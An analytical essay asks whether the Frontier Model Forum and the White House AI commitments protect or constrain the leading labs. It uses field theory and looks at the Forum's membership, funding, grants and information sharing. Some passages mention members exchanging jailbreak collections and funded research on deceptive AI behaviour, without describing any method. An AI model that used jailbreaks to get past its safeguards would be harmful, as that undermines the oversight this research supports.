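# Do Industry-Created AI Governance Bodies Protect the Leading Labs? The Frontier Model Forum, the White House Commitments and Field Theory

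## What is a governance unit, and why would it side with incumbents?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also do much of the work of governing them. Since 2023, they have founded an industry body, made public promises to governments and published policies on how they test their own products for danger. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time, though people disagree about where that threshold lies.

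The industry body is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. The companies described its purpose as the safe and responsible development of frontier models in a joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. When Amazon and Meta joined later, the FMF described itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to that purpose.

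The best-known promises are the White House commitments, eight voluntary pledges on safety, security and trust that seven companies made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. They are not legally binding, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

AI companies founded a body to make AI safe. It may serve the public, if the members hold one another to better practice than the market would, or the members themselves, if it lets them write the rules of their own business before anyone else does. Whom it serves matters more since The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), reported that three of the founders were planning a new standards body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

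The sociologists Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam argued in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011) that bodies of this kind, in any industry, usually protect the strongest members. They published a longer version as a book, *A Theory of Fields*, in 2012. Fligstein had studied large corporations and McAdam the civil rights movement, and they had come to think they were working on the same problem. Their vocabulary comes from both subjects, so they describe markets in terms that would also suit a protest campaign.

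### Fields, incumbents and challengers

The basic unit of the theory is the strategic action field, a social arena whose members watch one another and compete with a shared understanding of what is at stake, who holds power and what the rules are. They can share this understanding without thinking the arrangement is fair.

A field's boundaries depend on the issue at stake. The United States has about 2,500 four-year colleges, but Fligstein and McAdam point out that they do not normally form one field, because each college measures itself against a few rivals. If Congress took up a bill that threatened the tax status of them all, they would become a single field for as long as the fight lasted. In AI, the boundary affects who counts as a weaker player. The weaker players in the contest to sell the best model are smaller developers, while those in the wider contest over how anyone may build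 such models include researchers and campaigners who sell nothing.

Incumbents are the actors with disproportionate influence in a field, and its rules tend to reflect their interests. Challengers have little influence but can usually describe a different way to run the field. Despite the name, they usually conform, often grudgingly, and wait for an opening. They depend on the field as it stands for their survival, and a failed revolt could destroy them.

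A settlement is the set of rules and positions that members have agreed on or that someone has imposed on them. It is usually upset by an exogenous shock, a change from outside the field large enough to threaten it. Fligstein, in *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance* (2016), gives the example of the American market for corporate control, in which people buy and sell whole companies. For most of the twentieth century the managers of the largest corporations were the incumbents, and they decided which companies were bought and on what terms. After the high inflation and slow growth of the 1970s, the stock market valued many large firms at less than their assets and cash, and the managers could no longer cite good results. Institutional investors from outside raised money on the capital markets and reorganised companies without their managers' consent. They justified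 this with the doctrine of shareholder value, which holds that a corporation exists to raise its share price. The doctrine became part of corporate law, and the investors replaced the managers as incumbents.

An episode of contention is the struggle that comes after a shock and before a new settlement. A shock starts one only if somebody sees the change as a threat or an opportunity, controls an organisation through which to act on it, and then breaks the field's rules about acceptable conduct. Others then respond in kind. The episode lasts as long as people remain unsure what the rules are.

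A settlement does not need legal force either. Fligstein and McAdam's example in the book is their own former sociology department at the University of Arizona, whose members had once drafted a constitution to restrain an autocratic head. It had no legal standing, and the university still considered the head to be in full control. But members brought a copy to every faculty meeting and cited its text when they argued over contentious questions. The challengers had written the rules, and members followed them without legal enforcement, which is roughly what optimists hope for from voluntary pledges on AI. That is much easier to achieve in a department of colleagues who meet all the time than in an industry of rivals.

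### The claim and its hedges

Many fields also contain a governance unit, a body inside the field and separate from the state that oversees compliance with the field's rules and helps the field run smoothly. Fligstein and McAdam's examples include the trade associations in almost every industry, the bodies that accredit American universities, and the internal affairs divisions in which police officers investigate other officers. Their book also lists bond-rating agencies and the commissioner's office of any major sport.

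They qualify their claim about governance units. In the article, they write that "nearly all" of these units bear the imprint of the most powerful incumbents, and in the book, "virtually all". Whatever the founders say about their purpose, the units are "generally" there to safeguard the incumbents' interests and reinforce the incumbents' view of the field, not to arbitrate neutrally between incumbents and challengers. One can "ordinarily" expect them to defend the status quo, and in periods of conflict they are "a generally conservative force".

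In these sentences, Fligstein and McAdam make three separate claims, about influence, purpose and conduct in a fight. A body could reflect the influence of its strongest members and still restrain them on occasion. All three claims describe what is usual, so a single fair-minded trade association would not refute them, and they cannot by themselves show that the FMF sides with incumbents. Fligstein and McAdam support "nearly all" here with illustrations and give no count, which leaves open how to test the claim on a particular body.

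They also note an exception in the book's third chapter. A state occasionally imposes a governance unit on a field, typically to curb an incumbent and give everyone else a fairer chance. Such a unit acts as a neutral arbiter, "at least initially". Who set up the unit is therefore some indication of how it is likely to behave.

### Why the units lean towards the strong

People tend to create governance units when a field is forming or in crisis, and at both moments those with the most resources have the most say in the design. The core of the argument is that the unit then enforces the rules they wrote. This can favor incumbents even if no one behaves badly. For example, if the largest firms in a trade association draft its code around the way they already work, applying that code fairly to every member still preserves their lead.

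Staffing also inclines a governance unit toward incumbents. Fligstein and McAdam cite the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which officially exist to benefit every country. By informal custom, an American heads the Bank and a European heads the Fund, and Fligstein and McAdam judge that rich countries largely control both. The Frontier Model Forum resembles them in this respect, since the board members listed in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) are all executives of its six member firms. The member firms also fund the Forum. A company that joins must commit to at least three years of financial support, according to the Forum's *Membership* page.

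A governance unit is also useful to incumbents day to day. It takes over the work of managing the field, which the leading firms had to do themselves while the field was taking shape. It collects information and issues it in a standard form, so that challengers as well as incumbents come to describe the field in the same terms. Its existence alone makes the field look orderly and fair. Fligstein and McAdam list five jobs that such units may do inside the field: administration, information, regulation, enforcement and certification of members. In *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, the FMF sets itself the mandates of best practices, research and information sharing, which are mostly among the softer jobs on that list.

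Governance units do much of their work outside their own field. The commissioner of baseball routinely testifies before Congress on subjects from the sport's treatment under antitrust law to its drug policy. Fligstein and McAdam write that the heads of national trade associations typically spend far more time lobbying legislators, talking to counterparts abroad and drafting bills than they spend with the firms in their field. Over the years, this work builds friendships inside government that the unit can call on when trouble comes. The state also strengthens incumbents through what Fligstein and McAdam call certification. By licensing, recognising or consulting certain actors, officials confirm that these are the ones who count, and they acquire an interest in the arrangement they have endorsed.

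However, Fligstein and McAdam expect officials to back incumbents only while the incumbents can keep the field in order. If they can't, the state may step in. It can, for example, install new incumbents, promote some of the challengers or rebuild the governance unit.

Governance units are only one reason fields stay stable, though the blog essay *Organizations and strategic action fields* treats them as the theory's main explanation. Incumbents also have more money, allies in government and challengers who are afraid to lose what they have, and they would keep these advantages without the unit. In a crisis that threatens the whole field, challengers too may help create a governance unit and take part in it. When a serious conflict breaks out, control of the unit is almost always one of the things people fight over. Fligstein and McAdam's own account therefore allows for a governance unit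 that comes under new control or has to bargain.

### Hierarchies, coalitions and young fields

According to the fourth proposition in the 2011 article, whether a field becomes a hierarchy or a broad coalition depends largely on its members' initial resources. The more unequal these are, the more likely it is that a few members will rule the field. When several groups start with roughly equal resources, none can dominate, so they have to form a coalition.

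Fligstein and McAdam give the example of charities that feed the poor in an imaginary city. In one version, a single large charity wins the big donors and the support of local government, opens food banks all over town and presents itself as the only group able to serve everyone. Smaller charities struggle to find donors or clients. In the other version, there are only small charities, each with its own district and donors, and they form a council that divides up the territory. The charities do the same work in both versions and differ only in the resources they start with, yet the council in the second version is a governance unit that no dominant member controls.

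Most real fields mix the two forms, and frontier AI seems to as well. The few companies at the top are close enough in strength that none can dictate to the others, so they need a coalition among themselves. They also have far more money, computing power and staff than anyone else. Fligstein and McAdam describe this general arrangement as a dominant coalition facing a less organised opposition, and the FMF's membership fits that description well.

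Incumbents have less of an advantage in an emerging field, however, because the rules do not yet exist, nobody's position is secure, and people are still arguing about what the field is for. A coalition of relatively poor groups with skilled leaders can beat richer ones at this stage, because persuasion matters more before habits set. Fligstein suggests that almost all the real opportunities to innovate in a field come when it forms. Once it has settled, challengers mostly make small changes, and incumbents respond by imitating them, absorbing them or buying them off.

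A field can take a long time to form. In the book, the American car industry took about thirty years, from 1890 to 1920, and organised medicine took about fifteen. Frontier AI is young by comparison. The theory therefore yields two conflicting expectations. Extreme inequality at the start should produce a hierarchy, but the lack of settled rules should give outsiders a real chance. Fligstein and McAdam concede that this fluid stage is the hardest to make predictions about. The theory does imply that the design of a governance unit matters most early on, because the first version takes shape while the rules are still open and then helps to settle them.

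### Who is who in frontier AI

Fligstein and McAdam wrote before there was a frontier AI industry, so applying their terms to it takes judgment. The incumbents are easy to identify as the leading labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. Their position is partly a result of how the technology developed. The commercial internet rested on protocols that came from publicly designed frameworks, which left governments with some influence over it. According to IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict and cooperation, the private labs that advanced language models did so outside any such framework. The companies therefore had no earlier public settlement to inherit or overturn.

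The challengers are harder to place, because at least three groups fit the description and want different things. Safety advocates fear that very capable systems will escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and they want firm limits on the companies building them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, want room to publish and compete, and tend to worry about rules that only a large closed lab could meet. Critics of present harms object to discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The AI Now Institute, in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, highlighted a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave on the sidelines of the British AI Safety Summit in 2023. She accepted that existential threats were profound, but insisted on action against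 other threats "currently causing harm".

A rule that pleases one of these groups may do nothing for another, or may hurt it. Mandatory testing before release would benefit safety advocates, but it might hinder a small open-weight developer and would not help someone worried about biased hiring software. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a pledge that President Macron of France sponsored in November 2026, is a small example of this split. Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, signed the pledge alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

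Some evidence suggests that two of these groups, safety and ethics, are far apart, at least among researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into the two camps by vocabulary, then mapped who had written with whom. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps, so contact depends on very few people. The divide is probably not absolute, since about half of researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also note that the 2023 call for a moratorium on research had broad support in both camps, so co-authorship is only a rough guide to politics.

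This kind of division helps incumbents. Fligstein and McAdam's conditions for a real transformation of a field include an unusually strong shock, the defection of some incumbents or their allies, and united opposition from virtually all challengers. Incumbents can prevent that unity by making a concession to one group of challengers, or even by bringing it into the ruling coalition. A concession to safety advocates might therefore both improve safety and help the leading labs keep their position.

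Some challengers are already partly insiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues to describe the AI safety community as a small, close-knit group with outsized influence on policy. Open-weight development has also had some representation, since Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, has a seat on the FMF's board. An organisation can be an incumbent in one field and a challenger in another at the same time.

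A governance unit, in the strict sense, is an organisation inside the field, so the White House commitments do not qualify. They are a list of promises that a government brokered from outside. They come closer to certification. The title of the White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, presents the signatories as the leading firms, and such a public endorsement is useful to them whatever the promises say. But a government that brokers a pledge can later ask for more. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The FMF fits Fligstein and McAdam's concept much better, and SAFA would fit better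 still if its planners give it rules to enforce.

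## How could one tell whether a body protects incumbents or constrains them?

Almost anything an industry body does can look like protection of its strongest members. Strict rules can be said to favor the largest companies because only they can afford to comply, and weak rules because they let those companies carry on as before. The body can be accused of co-opting its critics if it invites them in and of excluding them if it doesn't. Someone who accepts all four descriptions will find entrenchment whatever the Frontier Model Forum does. The claim that a body protects incumbents is therefore useful only if whoever makes it says beforehand what would count against it.

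### Objections to the theory

The sociologists Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, judged Fligstein and McAdam's propositions too vague to test. One proposition holds that a field is less stable the more it depends on others for resources, or the lower it stands in the hierarchy of fields. The US federal government presumably stands at the top of that hierarchy, yet it gets almost all its money from taxes on companies and households. The proposition therefore implies both that the government is stable and that it is unstable.

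Goldstone and Useem also disputed the claim that governance units protect incumbents. They accepted that it may hold in traditional and authoritarian fields, but argued that in a field with a democratic design, the unit's purpose is to protect average and weaker members from the strong. They conceded that privileged groups emerge even there and try to take over the unit, so they expected a continuing struggle for control. This argument does little to defend the Frontier Model Forum, which was not designed as a democracy and whose board consists of its members' executives. But it suggests looking at who can remove a body's leaders. Goldstone and Useem point out that citizens can vote a government out, while workers who dislike a company's owner can only quit.

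They also object that incumbents start changes more often than challengers do. Toyota's leadership reshaped labour rules and factory operations to compete with General Motors, and Gorbachev began his reforms before any challenger had made an impact on the Soviet Union. If that is right, a leading lab may propose a new safety rule because it sees that the old arrangement is failing and wants to design the next one, so the proposal alone does not show that the lab accepts a constraint.

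Finally, governance units need money, staff and people who believe in the work. Goldstone and Useem cite the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's example of the associations that accredit American colleges, which have little power to regulate or tax. They rely on volunteers from one college to inspect another, which works only if the volunteers care about educational standards. An AI body that asked engineers from one lab to inspect a rival's model would need the same kind of commitment. Without it, the body might be too weak to protect or constrain anyone. Framing the question as a choice between entrenchment and leverage tends to hide that possibility.

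### What Fligstein and McAdam offer in reply

*A Theory of Fields* came out in the same year as this critique and is not a reply to it, but its chapter on method deals with some of the same problems. Fligstein and McAdam say that researchers can use the theory either as a set of propositions to test across many fields or as a set of concepts for making sense of one. They list eight propositions for testing, including one that links unequal starting resources to hierarchy. The claim that governance units guard incumbents' interests is not on the list. It appears in the questions they suggest for studying a stable field, where they ask how such units help to stabilise and reproduce it. In asking how, they assume that the units do this, which a sceptic would want to check.

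Fligstein and McAdam's response to another critic, Stephan Fuchs, shows how easily field theory can absorb an objection. In *The Field of Theory*, they defended a more empirical idea of what theory is for. They also suggested that their own book could explain Fuchs's anger, since sociological theory is itself a field in which people defend their turf. They may have been right about him, but a theory that can explain its critics' motives as well as its own successes badly needs tests written down in advance.

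Fligstein and McAdam warn against telling the history of a field as though the winners were bound to win. They say there are usually only two or three realistic ideas of how to organise a field when it is forming, and that the researcher should set out each one along with the resources behind it. They apply this to Cesar Chavez, who founded the United Farm Workers in competition with the much richer AFL-CIO, the national labour federation, and ask whether he would have succeeded if he had been working for the federation. They suspect that his ties to local communities mattered more than his personal gifts, and that another skilled organiser with the same ties might have beaten him. Their advice is also useful for studying a governance unit, where one can ask what alternatives were realistic when the companies founded it.

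Goldstone and Useem recommend a compatible approach, in which a researcher names specific events that the theory predicts, then searches the record to see whether and how often they happened. In their work on prison riots, they found that organised inmates were not enough to explain the outbreaks. Riots came where wardens disagreed so much with state officials or staff that the two sides stopped cooperating. There are too few AI bodies to establish whether "nearly all" of them serve incumbents, but researchers can still find out what these few have done.

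### What later research found

Later studies of fields support a weaker version of the claim. *Field or Fields?*, by Zietsma, Groenewegen and colleagues, reviewed 110 empirical articles on fields from five leading journals on organisations. Elite members often started changes, usually by adopting an innovation that preserved or increased their advantage under the existing rules. They typically resisted when a dispute threatened those rules and the distribution of power. Whether incumbents support a change that could displace them is therefore a better test than whether they support "change" or "safety" in general.

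The same review describes professional associations as sources of both stability and change. In one of its cases, the Dutch concrete industry's association had considerable influence over which innovations could succeed and favoured established firms over new entrants. In another, on sustainable tourism, the industry and its critics co-opted each other.

A field can also reach a new settlement without a struggle. *Field Theories and the Move Toward the Market in US Academic Science* (Berman, 2014) found that American university science became more commercial without any field-wide contest between incumbents and challengers, as new practices began locally and spread. An AI governance body could likewise entrench its members without anyone intending it, for example by circulating one lab's testing methods until regulators treated them as normal, so evidence about the founders' motives is less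 useful than it seems.

### Other reasons for rivals to cooperate

Entrenchment is only one reason competitors might form a governance body, and at least four others could produce one that looks much the same from outside.

The companies may share a reputation. If the public and legislators cannot tell one AI developer from another, an accident at the most careless company will hurt them all. Zietsma and colleagues note that associations sometimes develop and enforce standards to manage an industry's reputation. A body with this purpose should want careless firms as members, so that it can watch them, and should make compliance affordable for small ones. It should also become more active after an accident, including one at a non-member. A body that existed to protect incumbents would have less reason to help a weak rival meet the standard.

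A body might instead work as a club, whose members gain from a badge that customers, insurers or governments trust. The badge is valuable only if careless companies cannot get it, so a club needs entry conditions, inspections and a willingness to expel members. Like a cartel, a club keeps some companies out, but it should admit any company that meets the standard, however small, whereas an incumbents' body would find reasons to refuse a competent challenger. If members advertise their membership but nobody checks their conduct, the club explanation fails.

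The third explanation is a safety race. Suppose two labs each get 3 points if both test carefully and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful lab gets 1. Rushing is worth one point more whatever the other lab does, so both rush and get 2 instead of 3. A body could help by making each lab's restraint depend on the other's. This explanation predicts rules that slow the leaders, ways for rivals to check on one another, and requests for governments to bind companies that stay outside. An agreement among leading firms to hold back could also be an ordinary cartel, so it matters what they restrict. Restraint in their own most dangerous research fits the safety race, while rules that mainly burden companies further behind fit entrenchment.

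Decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy but doesn't change its daily practice, is the least flattering of the four. It predicts that policies will appear soon after public pressure, while budgets, staffing and release dates stay the same. *Social Movements and the Dynamics of Institutions and Organizations* (Schneiberg and Lounsbury, 2017) reviews research on such pressure. Protests can lower a company's share price, particularly when they concern workers or consumers, and companies have responded with social responsibility programmes and private governance schemes. Companies have also become better at organising against activists, sometimes through campaigns that imitate grassroots support. A policy that follows a protest does not prove decoupling, because the company may also have changed its practice. A more telling test is whether the company follows the policy when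 it conflicts with a launch the company wants.

These explanations can all be partly true of one body. Companies might come together to protect a shared reputation, and the strongest might then write the standard to suit themselves. The explanations' predictions are most useful where they conflict, as they do over whether the body will help small firms comply and whether it will slow the leaders down.

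### The settlement the leading labs would choose

Judging whether a rule serves incumbents requires knowing what they wanted before it existed, and company documents give a reasonable idea of that. The Frontier Model Forum's stated mandates do not include enforcement. The leading labs also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Each lab writes its own framework and can revise it. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare AI companies a patchwork of state laws.

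The incumbents' preferred settlement, then, has roughly four parts. Companies run their own safety tests or choose who runs them, publish frameworks they can change, and agree on technical standards in bodies they control. They also answer to one set of federal rules that does not require a licence before release.

The companies have disagreed about much of this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable systems. Microsoft proposed licences the same month in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Anthropic endorsed a California bill, SB 53, in September 2025, although OpenAI had hoped to avoid state laws like it. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

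Because of these differences, a rule that hurts one incumbent may suit the others. If the Forum restricted the release of model weights, Meta might lose and its closed competitors gain, so the rule would not simply be a victory over "the labs". Licensing would depart from the preferred settlement as defined here, but two incumbents once asked for it, and a costly licence could keep smaller companies out of the market. A departure from the settlement is evidence of constraint only if the leading companies bear a real share of the burden. Because their positions change, a rule should be compared with what they wanted when it was under discussion.

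### How one body can do both

A body can constrain its members on one question and protect them on another. Schneiberg and Lounsbury describe how some American consumer groups wanted to combine scientific product testing with support for trade unions and concern about how companies made the goods, while others wanted only impartial testing. The narrower idea won, and it produced the watchdogs and product ratings that people now take for granted. These watchdogs judged companies' products independently but no longer challenged companies over how they treated their workers.

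AI testing could easily go the same way. An industry body might make every member check whether its models can help someone build a biological weapon, and block the release of any that can. That would be a real gain for safety advocates, though critics focused on the harms AI already causes might get nothing. The same body might leave members free to decide how fast to build more capable systems, and present its tests as proof that nobody else needs a say.

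The balance between protecting and constraining incumbents can also shift over time. Zietsma and colleagues discuss the Equator Principles, a set of standards for responsible lending to large projects, which the banks designed to suit themselves. But once an industry has built an issue like responsible lending into its routines, the industry and the issue come to depend on each other. Outsiders can then quote the industry's own standard against it.

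The seven tests in the table can therefore give different answers for the same body, and they do not deserve equal weight. Membership and funding show who has influence, but a body that its members control may still restrain them. A rule that made a leading lab give up something it wanted is much stronger evidence of restraint. The lack of such a rule proves less in a young body, where a serious conflict may not have come up yet. The last test is the hardest because it concerns events that did not happen, including any stricter law that voluntary rules may have made less likely. The best available substitutes are the company's conduct before it joined, the conduct of similar companies outside the body, and any bills under serious discussion at the time.

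| Test | Finding that favours entrenchment | Finding that favours leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join and vote? | Only leading labs vote, or entry depends on size | Any developer that meets the standard can join, and outsiders have enough votes to change a decision |
| Who pays? | Leading labs can cut the budget after an unwelcome decision | Funding is secure, or much of it comes from elsewhere |
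| Who defines the hazard? | Members choose which dangers count and where the thresholds lie | Outsiders can add a danger that members would rather leave out |
| Has a rule cost a member something it wanted? | The cost falls on rivals, or members only do what they had already planned | A leading lab delays, changes or drops a product because of the rule |
| Do breaches have consequences? | A leading lab breaks a rule and keeps its standing | The body exposes, penalises or expels a leading lab |
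| Can outsiders see and use the results? | Members release summaries of their own choosing | Regulators and independent researchers get enough detail to act on |
| What would have happened without the body? | Stricter rules were likely, or the labs would have behaved the same way | The labs would have done less, and no stricter rule was close |

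## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and who controls it?

The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation with six well-known members. Its published documents show who pays for it and who sits on its board, but not how the board votes or what would happen to a member that ignored the Forum's advice.

### From four founders to six members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after signing the White House commitments. In their launch statement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, they promised a charter, a working group and an executive board, as well as an advisory board of people from different backgrounds who would help guide the Forum's strategy. The founders announced Chris Meserole as executive director that October, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the timeline in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*.

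The membership appears not to have changed since. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, lists the same six companies. When the Forum announced a new framework that November, it quoted staff from all of them except Meta, but this may mean only that Meta supplied no quote.

To join, a company must first show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In December 2026, a developer could therefore qualify by beating the best models of December 2025, even if several newer models were well ahead of its own. The Forum says it chose this definition to include more companies that could contribute. Even so, only two companies have joined the founders in more than three years.

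Applicants must also have a record on safety. The Frontier Model Forum requires them to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must support outside research and show that they have a safety review process that may delay or suspend a model's release. A company that dismissed the dangers would struggle to meet these conditions, but it could meet the review requirement without ever having delayed a release. The Forum's membership page describes no later inspections and no procedure for expelling a member. If membership is meant to separate careful companies from careless ones, the Forum checks for that only when they join, as far as outsiders can tell.

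### The board and the budget

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. Charities usually come under 501(c)(3). A business league exists to advance the common interests of a line of business, and the law allows it to lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying and describes its work as a public benefit.

Each member has one representative on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for the 2024 and 2025 financial years lists six, four of whom work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services. These job titles suggest that most members see the board as a job for staff who deal with governments, even though security and safety specialists do much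 of the technical work.

No outsider has a seat, and the promised advisory board seems to have been dropped. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI world that would inform the Forum's work. The 2026 version of the page does not mention one. The Forum does consult outsiders, for example in working groups on biosafety that met every two months, but it chooses whom to invite and when. An advisory board could not have overruled the companies, but it would have given critics a permanent place to object, and the founders once thought this was realistic.

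The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and its own operations depend on members' fees. If the six companies had paid equal shares in 2025, each would have contributed $500,000, but the annual report does not list their fees. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and administration for most of the rest. Members commit for three years, which gives the Forum some protection if one of them dislikes a decision. Still, $3 million would not pay for many engineers if the Forum wanted to hire its own to test members' models.

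Neither the annual report nor the governance page gives the number of staff, the bylaws or the voting rule. If the board needs unanimity, any member can block a standard that is against its interests. If a majority is enough, five companies could impose a standard on the sixth, and the Forum might then restrain one of the leading labs on behalf of the others. Outsiders also cannot tell who may dismiss the executive director, the kind of question Goldstone and Useem thought revealing about any governance unit. Public information does show that member companies hold every vote, so together they control the Forum.

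### The AI Safety Fund

The founders set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to pay for outside research. The fund's $12 million is four times the Forum's 2025 revenue. The four founding companies contributed, as did Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who finances work on AI risk, and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The annual report does not list how much each gave.

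A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund. That November the Forum awarded the second round, more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content.

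The takeover put an association of AI companies in charge of money for research on AI companies' products. This need not have been planned, since the Forum stepped in only because the previous manager was shutting down. But a researcher whose work might embarrass a member would want to know who within the Forum now chooses the recipients, and whether donors and outside experts have a say. The annual report does not include this information.

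Some of the grants have produced work that people outside the companies can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions with text and images that measure how well a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Regulators, academic researchers and companies' safety teams can obtain the test, so they don't have to rely on a developer's own account of what its model can do. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and planned to release them after checking whether publishing them would be dangerous.

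The virology test is probably the best evidence so far that the Forum's work can help outsiders hold its members to account. But it tests for a danger the members had already agreed to take seriously. The Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. People who worry more about discrimination or surveillance have no evident way to change these priorities.

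### What the members share with one another

In March 2025 the six companies signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three categories it covers. The first is vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The second is threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a weapon or acting with a high degree of autonomy.

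Sharing is voluntary, and only member companies receive the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, all to do with safety and security. A company could, for example, use a rival's report of a jailbreak to strengthen its own defences or design a better test. The limits matter partly because competition law makes it risky for rivals to exchange confidential information. The Forum and the companies' lawyers spent about a year defining what members could share and setting up legal protections. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a more modest version, arranging for researchers at other firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

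According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 the companies had used their information-sharing agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

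The update does not give the number of exchanges or identify any flaw that a company fixed because a rival warned it. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had written in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of implementation and use were unclear. The update cleared up only a little of this. There are good reasons to keep the contents of a jailbreak collection secret, but it is hard to see what an attacker would learn from the number of warnings sent in a year.

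The Forum's original mandate was to share information among companies, governments and others with a stake, but governments have also had to wait for that information. For now, the members-only information-sharing arrangement is the Forum's most useful output for members and the least visible to outsiders. In May 2026 the Forum described the arrangement as a first step and said it was working to include other frontier companies and exploring what it might share with governments.

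### Reports on safety frameworks

The Forum mostly publishes technical guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports. Many of them cover how to put a safety framework into practice, such as how to decide what level of capability should trigger extra precautions.

The Frontier Model Forum mostly describes what companies already do. It calls its overview in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) a "snapshot of current practices", and it also outlines existing approaches in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In the latter, it leaves open how to choose the baseline for judging the extra risk a model creates and suggests that the industry might benefit from a common approach.

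Writing down current practice can still raise standards, since a company with a weak testing programme can see what the others do. The Forum has also identified some agreement, such as an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities should lead to further tests or stronger safeguards. By February 2026 every member had published a safety framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But it is difficult to credit the Forum with this, because the same companies had promised such frameworks to governments in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

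The companies' safeguards also differ in quality despite their membership. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models. It found no reliable jailbreaks for the two strongest, both from Forum members, but hundreds for the two weakest, one of them from another member.

In an early brief from March 2025, the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some that companies should keep to themselves. Such a system is sensible for information that could help someone build a weapon. But it also reflects the members' own views on what outsiders should know, and a company could be tempted to move an awkward result into a more private tier.

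### Advice to governments

Fligstein and McAdam expected the heads of trade associations to spend much of their time with legislators and officials. The Forum does some of this despite its policy against lobbying. Between September 2024 and March 2026, it submitted five public comments to US government bodies, on subjects from chemical and biological models to the security of AI agents.

The Forum's May 2026 brief concerns what companies should tell governments when something goes wrong. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified kind of event, and from incident response, which is the work of containing the damage. The Forum argues that confusing the three leads to bad rules. If the legal definition of an incident is too broad, officials may receive so many reports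 that they miss the serious ones. If deadlines are too short, companies may report before they understand what happened. And if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will share less.

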